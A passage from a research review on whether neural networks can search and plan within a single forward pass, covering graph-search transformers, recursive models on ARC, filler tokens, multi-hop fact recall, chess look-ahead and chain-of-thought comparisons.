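At first, performance depended mostly on the training puzzles. In randomly generated networks, the goal is usually only one or two steps from where the paths divide. A six-layer model trained on these networks did badly when this distance, called the lookahead, was five. Saparov and colleagues then built puzzles in which every lookahead was equally common and shortcuts did not help. A model of the same design, trained on 883 million of these puzzles with up to 41 points each, solved new ones almost perfectly. When they limited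 the training puzzles to a lookahead of at most 12, the model solved puzzles with lookaheads of 13 and 14 but not higher.

They then worked out how the model did it, by changing individual attention weights and tracing which ones affected the answer. The model works on every point in the network at once, keeping a set of the other points that can be reached from each. If point 3 is in the set for point 1, and point 5 is in the set for point 3, the next layer can add 5 to the set for 1. Merging sets can double their reach with every layer. Because the model follows all the paths in parallel, it never has to backtrack from a dead end.

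This is a clear counterexample to the idea that a single pass cannot search at all, but the search did not scale well. With eight-layer models, the share of 14 training runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the networks of links grew. On networks of up to 31 points, larger models were no more reliable at finding the full solution. Written steps helped less than the proofs might suggest. Saparov and colleagues trained three-layer models to predict the next point that a depth-first search would visit, given the points visited so far. The models learned this at every size tested, which fits the theory that written search needs only a fixed number of layers, but they still had more trouble as the networks grew. Part of the reason may be the problem that Kraus and colleagues identified, since the model has to find the right entry in a long, shuffled list of links at each step.

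Later work suggests that some failures of this kind come from the training data. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied how transformers learn to tell whether two points in a network are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this for networks in which no two connected points are more than 3ᴸ steps apart. Training on networks within this range pushes the model towards the correct method, while training on wider ones pushes it towards guessing from how many links each point has. When they removed the wider networks from the training data, standard transformers learned the correct method too.

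I doubt this fully explains the earlier failures, because eight rounds of doubling could cover 256 steps, far more than a network of a few dozen points needs. The benefit of scale also depends on the shape of the network. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found that increasing model size helped more on grids than on sets of separate chains. Saparov and colleagues left open whether much larger models, a different order of training examples or looped layers would do better.

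### Learning to search in writing

Seeing examples of search during training helps a model write out a search of its own, but most training text contains finished solutions without the dead ends that came before them. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee et al., 2024) tested the effect of including the dead ends, using Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 with a changing target. Given 74, 24, 36 and 44 and a target of 18, a clean solution is 74 + 24 = 98, then 36 + 44 = 80, then 98 − 80 = 18. The search record for the same puzzle lists five possible first steps and a further step from each, then returns to 74 − 44 = 30, which leads to 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18.

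Gandhi and colleagues trained one 250-million-parameter model on clean solutions to 500,000 puzzles and another on search records for the same number of puzzles. Twelve simple search programs produced the records, only 57% of which reached the target. The model trained on search records still solved 51.27% of new puzzles, against 25.73% for the model trained on solutions. It also kept track of its position in the search and did the arithmetic itself, making about two arithmetic errors per search.

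Further training that rewarded correct answers added five or six percentage points. The improved models solved about 36% of a set of training puzzles that the original searches had failed to solve, and about 4% of puzzles that none of the twelve programs could solve. On this game, a transformer can try options, abandon them and return to earlier positions without a program directing it. It learned to do this from training data that recorded the searches of such programs.

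But the comparison favored the search model, which could write up to about 4,000 tokens while the other wrote one short solution. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) matched the compute by letting a direct model, trained only on correct solutions, make many independent attempts with the same number of arithmetic operations that a backtracking model used for one long search. The direct model was scored as correct if any attempt was right.

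The direct model did better than the backtracking model on Countdown at every budget, but worse on hard Sudoku puzzles. The Countdown models had 17 million parameters and the Sudoku models 38 million, and neither result reversed at sizes from 3 million to 144 million. Qin and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from the depth of the search. Countdown with four numbers takes three moves and has 1,152 possible paths, so starting again loses little work. A hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill, so starting again loses a lot.

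They tested this by changing the depth. In a longer Countdown, the player had to make a fifth number from the first four, then combine it with three more to reach the target. This shrank the direct model's lead and sometimes reversed it. Filling in ten more cells of each Sudoku reduced the 38-million-parameter backtracking model's lead, though results for a smaller model were unclear. These results agree with the theorem of Mirtaheri and colleagues that independent short attempts are much less likely to succeed when the route is longer.

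The backtracking model also lost on Countdown because it too closely copied the search program whose records it was trained on. It tended to make more mistakes on the puzzles where the program did, and it wrote out steps that it could have done internally. Leaving the last step of each search out of the training records raised its score from 102 to 124 of 200 test puzzles. Reinforcement learning raised the original model's score to nearly 70%, above the search program's 57%.

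Reinforcement learning affected the direct model differently. The model solved 82 of the 200 puzzles on its first attempt, all of which the earlier version could solve within 64 attempts, but its answers became less varied and further attempts helped little. The direct model's success with many attempts also depended on a perfect check of each answer. When Qin and colleagues chose the most common answer instead, accuracy stayed close to that of a single attempt. Countdown is therefore weak evidence against backtracking for problems that lack an easy way to recognize a correct answer.

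### The Tiny Recursive Model

A network can also repeat its own computation without writing anything. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, built the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, around a single network with two layers and up to 7 million parameters. It works with three sets of numbers: x represents the puzzle, y the current answer, and z the working that led to it. In outline, the loop is:

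```
repeat up to 16 times:
    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 6 times:
            z ← network(x, y, z)
        y ← network(y, z)
```

The network updates its working six times while the answer stays fixed, then uses the result to revise the answer. Three such rounds make one improvement step. Each step runs the two layers 21 times, equivalent to 42 layers, so sixteen steps are equivalent to 672 layers.

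During training, each improvement step ends by comparing the current answer with the correct one, and the difference determines how the weights change. The next step starts from the y and z that the last one produced, so the network is trained to improve partly wrong answers, including its own. On a test puzzle there is no such comparison, and the network has to revise its answer without a verifier. It iterates on a single candidate answer, whereas a tree search also stores alternatives.

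TRM solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles after training on only about 1,000 examples. Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests on this set give good reason to think the loop matters. Cutting each improvement step from the equivalent of 42 layers to 12 lowered accuracy to 73.7%. A four-layer network with fewer repetitions reached 79.5% despite having slightly more total depth, so running a small network more often worked better than running a larger one less often. The largest drop among these tests, to 56.5%, came when the training signal passed through only the last update instead of the whole final round, although the loop was just as long.

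TRM scored about 45% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Much larger language models available earlier in 2025, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored lower. It is less clear whether recursion explains these scores.

### How much does recursion add on ARC?

TRM simplified the earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which had 27 million parameters. HRM used two networks that updated at different speeds, which its developers justified by comparison with the brain, and it also improved its answer over repeated outer steps. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025) analyzed the design's components. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

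Replacing the two-speed arrangement with an ordinary transformer of similar size made little difference. Jolicoeur-Martineau quotes figures from the analysis showing that the inner recursion raised accuracy from 35.7% to 39.0%, while training over several outer steps raised it from 19% to 39%. ARC Prize found that the outer loop mattered most during training, and that most of the score came from fitting the particular puzzles in the evaluation, with little transfer from other puzzles.

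*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found a similar pattern in the released TRM model, which reached most of its final accuracy at the first recursion step. Voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added 10.75 percentage points. The model also receives a label identifying each puzzle, and it solved none when the label was blank or random. It had learned the puzzles' rules from their example pairs during training and needed the label to select which one to apply. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the network works out a new rule by running more recursion steps.

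Mithil Vakde then removed the recursion altogether in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, training an ordinary eight-layer transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model nearly matched TRM, scoring 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Removing its puzzle labels lowered the ARC-AGI-1 score to 24%, and so did replacing its three-dimensional position encoding with a one-dimensional one. Vakde objects to calling TRM a 7-million-parameter model, because that figure leaves out more than 100 million trained weights that store the puzzle labels.

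Other small models without a recursive network have done as well or better. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, Hu and colleagues (2026) treated the grids as pictures and trained a standard vision transformer on them. N8python's 50-million-parameter transformer (*ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*) scored only 9% until it trained on the test puzzles' examples and combined its answers to 128 altered versions. CompressARC has 76,000 parameters and trains a new network for every puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025).

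| Model | Recursive network? | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | Yes, two networks at different speeds | 40% |
| TRM | Yes, one two-layer network | 45% |
| Vakde's transformer | No | 44% |
| Hu and colleagues' vision transformer | No | 60.4% |
| N8python's transformer | No | 47.75% |
| CompressARC | No | 20% |

Training data and scoring differ between these models, so small gaps between their scores mean little. Vakde's result shows that a model can reach a score similar to TRM's without recursion, but not how TRM itself would score without it, because the two models also differ in their layers, position encoding and training. Recursion may well help more on Sudoku, where filling one cell can depend on many earlier deductions in sequence, than on ARC puzzles whose rules take only a few steps to apply.

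All six models share one kind of iteration. Each trains on the example pairs of the puzzles it will have to solve, repeatedly predicting an output, measuring the error and adjusting its weights. ARC Prize counts this as a refinement loop that adjusts weights instead of a written program and uses the example pairs as the check. On that view, much of the iteration behind these scores happens before the model sees the test grid.

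Training a small network can take a lot of computation, even though the network needs little storage. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) estimated that the contest allowed about one thirty-second of the compute needed to train TRM from scratch, so the paper started from a model already trained on public puzzles.

### Latent reasoning in language models

Researchers have also built looped language models, a type of latent-reasoning model. Latent-reasoning models work through a series of internal states instead of writing a chain of thought. It is harder to tell what they are doing because there are no written steps to read.

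*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) recorded which answer one such model favoured after each internal step on multiple-choice questions. The study counted a reversal when the model favoured one answer for at least three steps in a row, then another for at least three, and finished with the second. Reversals occurred on 32% of the questions in their basic form, and accuracy on those questions was 34% higher than on the rest. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The model often seemed to start with an answer that merely sounded relevant and then correct itself.

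Revising its answers may have made the model more accurate, as the study concludes, but the questions that led to reversals could have differed from the rest in other ways, and only 52% of the reversals ended at the correct answer. Stopping the model before it revised its answers to the same questions would be a better test. Switching between a few listed options is also easier than the search in Countdown or Sudoku, because the question already contains every alternative and the model doesn't have to construct or store the positions it might return to.

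## What large models do without writing anything down

Researchers have also measured directly how much large language models can do in one pass. Some make a model answer immediately and count the correct answers, which shows how hard a problem it can solve but not how it solves it. Others change the numbers inside a model and observe the effect on its output. This can show how the model reaches its output, but only for the few examples they have examined closely.

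### Competition problems answered at once

For *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025), Ryan Greenblatt gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems, about two-thirds of them from an American middle-school contest. He told the models to reply with only a number. A long number can take several passes to write, but the model has to get the first digits right on the first pass. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems this way, and 91% when it could first write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

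One of the problems asks how many ways there are to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five and the next has three, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. Opus 4.5 got this right without writing any steps, after reading the question five times. It got the wrong answer when asked how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11 (there are eight).

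Greenblatt converted these results into human working time with a method from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The method assigns each problem the time a person needs to solve it, fits a curve to the model's success rate across those times, and finds the "time horizon", the problem length at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts. Given five copies of each question, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that take a person three to four minutes, so its time horizon on this set is roughly three to four minutes.

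Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a contest for strong high-school students, instead of timing people. The model's success rate fell smoothly as its estimates rose, which is some reason to trust them. But Opus 4.5 was also one of the models tested, and if it overestimates the time for problems it finds hard, the curve will look smoother than it would with real human times.

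Minutes are also an awkward unit for this question because they measure all the work a person does, including reading and arithmetic, while a single pass limits only the number of steps that depend on one another. A four-minute problem might need just three or four such steps. The result also depends on the choice of problems. When METR (2026) updated its task set, it acknowledged that this slightly changed the quantity it was estimating.

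Memorized answers could inflate the scores too. Greenblatt rejected several better-known problem sets because Opus 4.5 immediately solved 80–90% of their problems and did no better on easy ones than on hard ones. This strongly suggests that it had seen the answers. His replacement set doesn't show that pattern, though he thinks some of its problems probably appeared in training data with their answers.

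Performance has improved quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, solved 37% of the competition problems, and its successor solved 45% six months later. The time measure is harder to extend to older models. Measuring GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 3 and 3.5 would require more problems that take under half a minute, and Greenblatt doubts that time estimates mean much for problems that short. Any growth rate that starts from these models would therefore be unreliable.

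His second test, which gives a longer record, uses randomly generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means division rounded down to a whole number. Models are very unlikely to have seen the answers.

| Model | Released | Correct, question given once | Correct, question given ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
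| GPT-4 | 2023 | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 44.0% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53.2% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 25.0% | 33.3% |

GPT-5.1, released a month before GPT-5.2, scored 15.7% on a single reading, hardly better than GPT-4o, although it was much stronger overall. Models' skill at reasoning in writing seems to improve somewhat separately from their skill at reasoning within a pass. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may well do better.

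### Repeated questions and filler

Repetition raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems from 45% to 51%. Filler had the same effect, whether it was the numbers from 1 to 300, rows of dots or Latin-like nonsense text. Greenblatt estimates that models that benefit from repetition gain about 30% in time horizon. The earliest model to benefit measurably was Claude Opus 3, from 2024, so the failures Pfau and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 seem specific to older models.

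The extra text might give the network more positions at which to compute, as the dots did in small models, or it might just act as a cue that changes how the model responds. Greenblatt told models that the filler was there to give them space to work, but deleting that explanation from the prompt lowered Opus 4.5's score by less than a point. *Reading Between the Dots* has stronger evidence for the computing explanation. On sums that required recalling one fact, filler after the question raised the accuracy of the open model DeepSeek V3 from 54% to about 72%, while filler before the question gave no gain on any of the study's tasks. The model can't use positions before the question to work on it, because information only moves forward along the text.

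But scrambled filler raised accuracy about ten points less than ordered filler. Extra space alone can't explain this, since both provide the same amount. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found even larger differences between kinds of filler in Qwen3-235B. On four-digit multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals, fruits or colors cut it from around 90% to almost zero. Every kind of filler helped on a task that involved counting variables, and none helped on arithmetic. The paper concludes that some filler changes the model's mode of behavior instead of adding computation. Both explanations are probably right for some combinations of model, task and filler.

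Like the dots, filler can add parallel computation but not serial depth, so these gains are evidence that models can use the extra computation, not that they iterate.

### Two facts, three facts, four facts

To say which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model has to recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Greenblatt tested such chains of facts in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. He combined unrelated facts, so that training text was unlikely to contain the whole chain, and chose question types for which the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. He also avoided phrases that practically name the answer, such as "the 17th US president" for Andrew Johnson.

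Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-fact questions and 34% of three-fact questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-fact questions, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini and Opus 4 results are from tests with filler. Without it, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%.

Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and marked an answer wrong if the service returned any reasoning. There is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it, which would inflate its scores.

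As late as July 2024, the literature review *Whirlwind Tour of Chain of Thought Literature Relevant to Automating Alignment Research* (by sevdeawesome) cited research indicating that models' ability to reason from facts learned in training did not improve much with scale. Leo Gao had predicted in January 2023 that models would keep struggling to combine facts without writing anything down, and proposed two test questions. The easier one asks for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

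The harder question asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead, since 76 + 6 = 82. Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 was wrong in every attempt. Greenblatt wrote hundreds of similar questions and found the same contrast. Opus 4.5 could add two recalled numbers 86% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 7% when it also had to name the element with that number. A model can recall the two numbers in parallel, but it has to add them before it can find the element.

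When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them, Opus 4.5 followed chains of two and three facts perfectly and chains of four more than 75% of the time. This task was easier because the model only had to match strings in the text. Still, the result shows that the model has enough layers for four dependent look-ups, and that much of the difficulty is in retrieving facts from its weights.

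The layout of the weights may explain this. A model can look up information in its prompt from any layer, but a fact stored in its weights may be available only in certain layers. If the previous step finishes after those layers, the model can't use the fact. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) offers some support. It trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, so they could not have memorized the combinations. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing anything down, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Models may store a widely repeated fact in more places than one learned only in brief extra training, though this result alone doesn't establish that.

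### Look-ahead in a chess network

These tests can't show whether a model considers several possibilities before it answers. The best evidence on that comes from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an external tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search and studied the network alone. It is a transformer with 15 layers that treats each square like a token and gives every legal move a probability in one pass. Without search, it reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

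They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook then checkmates on h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the network used that later move. They ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied its internal numbers for a single square into a run on the original board. If the output changes, the numbers they replaced must have held information that the network needed. In layer 10, patching the square the player would move to on their next turn reduced the odds of the correct first move enough, on average, to turn a 50% probability into 13%, while patching most other squares had far less effect.

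They also found an attention head that carries information from that future square to the square of the immediate move. Setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, could lower a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal numbers predicted the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for one trained on a network with random weights.

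The interventions are convincing evidence that the network uses information about a future move. But Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play in each puzzle. They did not test whether the network compares that line with others, and comparing lines is what they would call search.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) ran that test on 609 puzzles in which the network gave two good lines about equal probability. Disrupting the square of the later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a network compares alternatives within a pass. The network seems to follow both lines in parallel, with no sign that it tries one, rejects it and goes back. Cruz found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves,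 though they were weak by then. He could not determine whether the behavior is real planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analysis on puzzles whose solutions the network appears to find and then discard, and concluded that learned preferences can override look-ahead when the network chooses a move.

Generalizing from Leela to language models is risky. Leela's network learned from the results of tree searches run by an earlier version, so its training rewarded it for compressing search into a single pass. Training on ordinary text rewards this much less.

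### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", internal signals that each tend to respond to a recognizable concept. They gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming line. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

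The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise until the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit", and when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme, it ended with "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*. They could also change the ending by inserting a feature for "green", but only when they inserted it at the line break. They concluded that the planned word shapes the rest of the line as well as its ending.

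The model chooses a rhyme word in advance and writes toward it, which seems to contradict LeCun's claim that language models can't plan their answers. It also represents more than one candidate word. Search would require some evaluation of where each candidate leads, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the model worked out a line for each word and compared them. The result is consistent with a ranked shortlist of rhymes, where the second choice takes over if the first is removed.

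It is also unclear how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they studied, and their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist and acknowledge that the selection is biased.

### What counts as a plan

Researchers can often predict a model's later words from its internal numbers, but this is weak evidence of planning. For example, a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 doesn't need to plan its later words for them to be predictable. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore set two conditions for planning. The model's internal representation of a future word must cause it to write that word, and must also cause it to write earlier words that prepare for that word. If a model already represents "Austin" while reading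 "the capital of Texas", that representation meets the second condition only if it helps cause the model to write "is", which the model would probably have written anyway.

Researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to settle on "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a". The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right. Switching off the features for the planned word made a correct "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which seem to have a weak form of the same mechanism.

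This is planning one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time on couplets and often identified a rhyme early, but found no sign that the models shaped the line to lead up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on rhymes and question answering, and reported both kinds of influence, with circuits similar to those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two studies use different tests, so they may disagree mostly about how strong an influence has to be to count as planning.

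A model's plan may also become more definite as it writes. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) asked a Llama and a Qwen model to generate random samples and tried to predict later tokens from the models' internal numbers. The predictions were much worse for tokens further ahead, but improved as the model wrote more. This suggests that what a model has already written helps determine what it will write later, even when the text contains no explicit reasoning, though it doesn't prove planning by Hanna and Ameisen's standard.

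### Short computations or stored patterns?

A sceptic could say that all this is recall. The octopus answer, 105, is a standard result in counting that a model might have learned along with the idea of pairing eight objects. Familiarity does matter, since Opus 4's score on two-fact questions rose from 31% to 52% when Greenblatt used better-known facts. A model might simply associate "rabbit" with "grab it". Even Leela might have learned a large set of tactical patterns, each with a typical follow-up.

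But recall of whole answers can't explain the random arithmetic or most of the odd pairings of facts. Lindsey and colleagues also found direct evidence of an intermediate step. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". Replacing these with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut that ran directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model was both reasoning in two steps and using a stored association for the same answer.

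In Greenblatt's results, a question's difficulty depends on both how well models know the facts and how many steps have to happen in order. If models relied only on familiarity, the number of steps shouldn't matter. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 60% with two facts to 34% with three, and was at or near chance with four. Another drop of the same proportion would have left it at about 19%. The sharper fall suggests that the model runs out of usable layers and isn't merely accumulating errors, although questions of different lengths also used different facts.

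The number of layers is still only a rough guide to how much a model can do without writing. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way for AI companies to report the longest series of dependent operations a model can carry out without passing through something readable, such as a written token. A large transformer has far more of this depth than three look-ups would seem to need, and current training turns only part of it into useful steps. Better training could therefore let a model of the same design do more in one pass, but it would still have to write down intermediate results for longer chains of steps.

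## Chain-of-thought prompting tested against direct answers

The simplest way to test whether written steps supply the serial depth that a single pass lacks is to ask one model the same questions twice, first for an immediate answer and then for reasoning followed by an answer.

Wei and colleagues started this line of work in 2022 by putting worked examples in the prompt. Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the examples weren't necessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-3's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from about 10% to 40%, according to *BRAID* (2025). At first only very large models benefited. Kurtulush cites a 2022 result in which written steps began to beat direct answers on GSM8K at about 68 billion parameters. The required size has since fallen, partly because developers now train models on chains of thought, as *Agentic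 Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

### Where written steps help

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer. Those 110 papers contained 1,218 comparisons. The average gain from a chain of thought was 14.2 percentage points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.1% without a chain and 56.8% with one.

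Published comparisons may overstate a method's benefits, because researchers have more reason to publish a gain than a null result. Sprague and colleagues therefore ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and found the same pattern. The gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Writing out steps made little or no difference on questions about common sense, language understanding or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply.

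The results on MuSiQue fit the depth explanation less well. Its questions require the answer to one part to look up the next, yet written steps gave no overall improvement. Two or three look-ups may fit within a single pass, but the single-pass tests of recalled facts suggest that many models struggle with even that.

Sprague and colleagues also separated planning from execution. They had models translate a problem into a formal plan, such as a set of equations, and compared three ways of carrying it out. Models carried out the plan better when they wrote out the steps than when they answered directly, but an ordinary equation or logic solver did better still. Much of the benefit of a chain therefore seems to come from carrying out calculations, which a program can do more reliably. Sprague and colleagues acknowledge that a chain uses more computation than a direct answer, and that a fair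 comparison would give both the same amount.

### A pre-registered test on three open models

Kurtulush tested whether the gain from chain of thought depends on the number of serial steps. Kurtulush registered the predictions publicly in May 2026, after seeing one model's accuracy on two of the five benchmarks. Each model answered 800 questions per benchmark, except on HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions and where each model answered all 164 questions. The limit for a direct answer was 32 tokens on most benchmarks, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval. With a chain of thought, the limit was 2,048. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions and is unrelated to Chollet's puzzles.

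| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B, direct → chain | Llama-3.1-8B, direct → chain | Qwen-2.5-32B, direct → chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1% → 91.1% | 13.8% → 73.6% | 39.9% → 93.8% |
| MATH | 16.8% → 84.3% | 4.7% → 63.3% | 31.9% → 87.3% |
| MMLU | 74.1% → 78.7% | 68.8% → 71.3% | 82.0% → 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5% → 90.5% | 82.2% → 85.5% | 94.5% → 95.2% |
| HumanEval | 74.4% → 45.7% | 51.8% → 61.0% | 62.2% → 85.4% |

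The gains were between 54 and 68 points on the two mathematics sets, and between 0 and 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Kurtulush had also predicted that written steps would lower accuracy on shallow questions, but they did not. The only significant loss was 28.7 points, by the smallest model on HumanEval, which Kurtulush does not explain.

The most informative result is that, within each mathematics benchmark, direct answers became much less accurate as problems needed more steps, while answers with a chain of thought did not. Kurtulush counted the calculation steps in each GSM8K solution. Answering directly, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 54% of one-step problems and 18% of those with four to six steps. With a chain, it solved 98% and 92%. On MATH, direct accuracy fell from 46% to 15% as the number of equations rose, while accuracy with a chain stayed between 82% and 89%.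 Problems with more steps are probably harder in other ways too, but those difficulties should also lower accuracy with a chain, which hardly changed.

Memorized answers don't explain the gap either. GSM-Symbolic changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems but keeps the steps, and the three models still gained 60 to 65 points on it from writing out their reasoning.

The rest of the study warrants caution because the chain gives a model both more serial steps and more total computation, and the design does not separate the two, as Kurtulush acknowledges. The HumanEval comparison is especially loose. A model can do a lot of its reasoning in 256 tokens of code, so the test compares writing code immediately with explaining it first.

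The theoretical labels are also unreliable. Kurtulush assigned each benchmark a type of computation from Chen and colleagues' proof, then had another model, Google's Gemma 2, classify individual questions. Agreement was 0.293 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, against a target of 0.7. The labels matched on 96% of GSM8K questions, but on only 1.5% for ARC-Challenge and 4.3% for HumanEval. Kurtulush replies that the predictions depend only on whether a task is deep or shallow. That works for the mathematics sets, which have a step count for each problem. But MMLU and ARC-Challenge have no such count, and the models may recall the answers.

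An early draft wrongly reported that chains harmed accuracy on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The scoring script took the first capital letter in the reply as the answer, so a reply that went through options A to D was scored as A. Another script left stray end-of-text markers in the generated code, which stopped the code from running and cut the large Qwen model's direct score on HumanEval from 62.2% to 15.9%. Kurtulush corrected both errors, but apparently not everywhere, since the published HumanEval results by depth still average 15.9% when weighted by the number of problems. Those results should not count as evidence for the gradient.

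### What the instruction adds to newer models

The instruction "Think step by step" helps newer models less, because many of them write out their steps anyway. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found that it still gave modest improvements, far smaller than those in Kojima and colleagues' original work. The paper compares the phrase to the hand-designed features of earlier AI systems, which helped until models learned something better.

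*QuantumBench* (2025) gave the chain-of-thought instruction to ten models without reasoning training, on questions about quantum science. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gained the most. The chat version of GPT-5 gained little, although its replies cost more. The paper infers that just extending elementary reasoning can't solve the questions that a strong model still gets wrong. In a chart-reading test, *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) attributes the improvement to the newer model rather than to the prompts.

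The effect can still be large in either direction. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% on one level of a spatial-reasoning test and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points on the same level. On the hardest level, most open models lost 14 to 27 points, but many of these failures were formatting errors. The test required answers in JSON, and 11 of 13 models produced valid JSON less often when they reasoned first. Mistral-7B's share of valid replies fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. As with Kurtulush's first draft, a measured loss of reasoning ability can result from how the test collects answers.

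These studies provide little evidence about the value of written steps to a reasoning model, because it writes a chain with or without the instruction. Greenblatt ran a better test by stopping Claude Opus 4.5 from writing a chain at all. Its score on competition problems fell from 91% to 45%, so the steps still matter a great deal to such a model, even if it no longer needs the instruction to write them.

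### Cutting and altering the chain

Higher accuracy with a chain doesn't prove that the answer depends on the chain's content. The model might reach an answer early and write the rest as a justification. Researchers test this by altering the chain and checking whether the answer changes.

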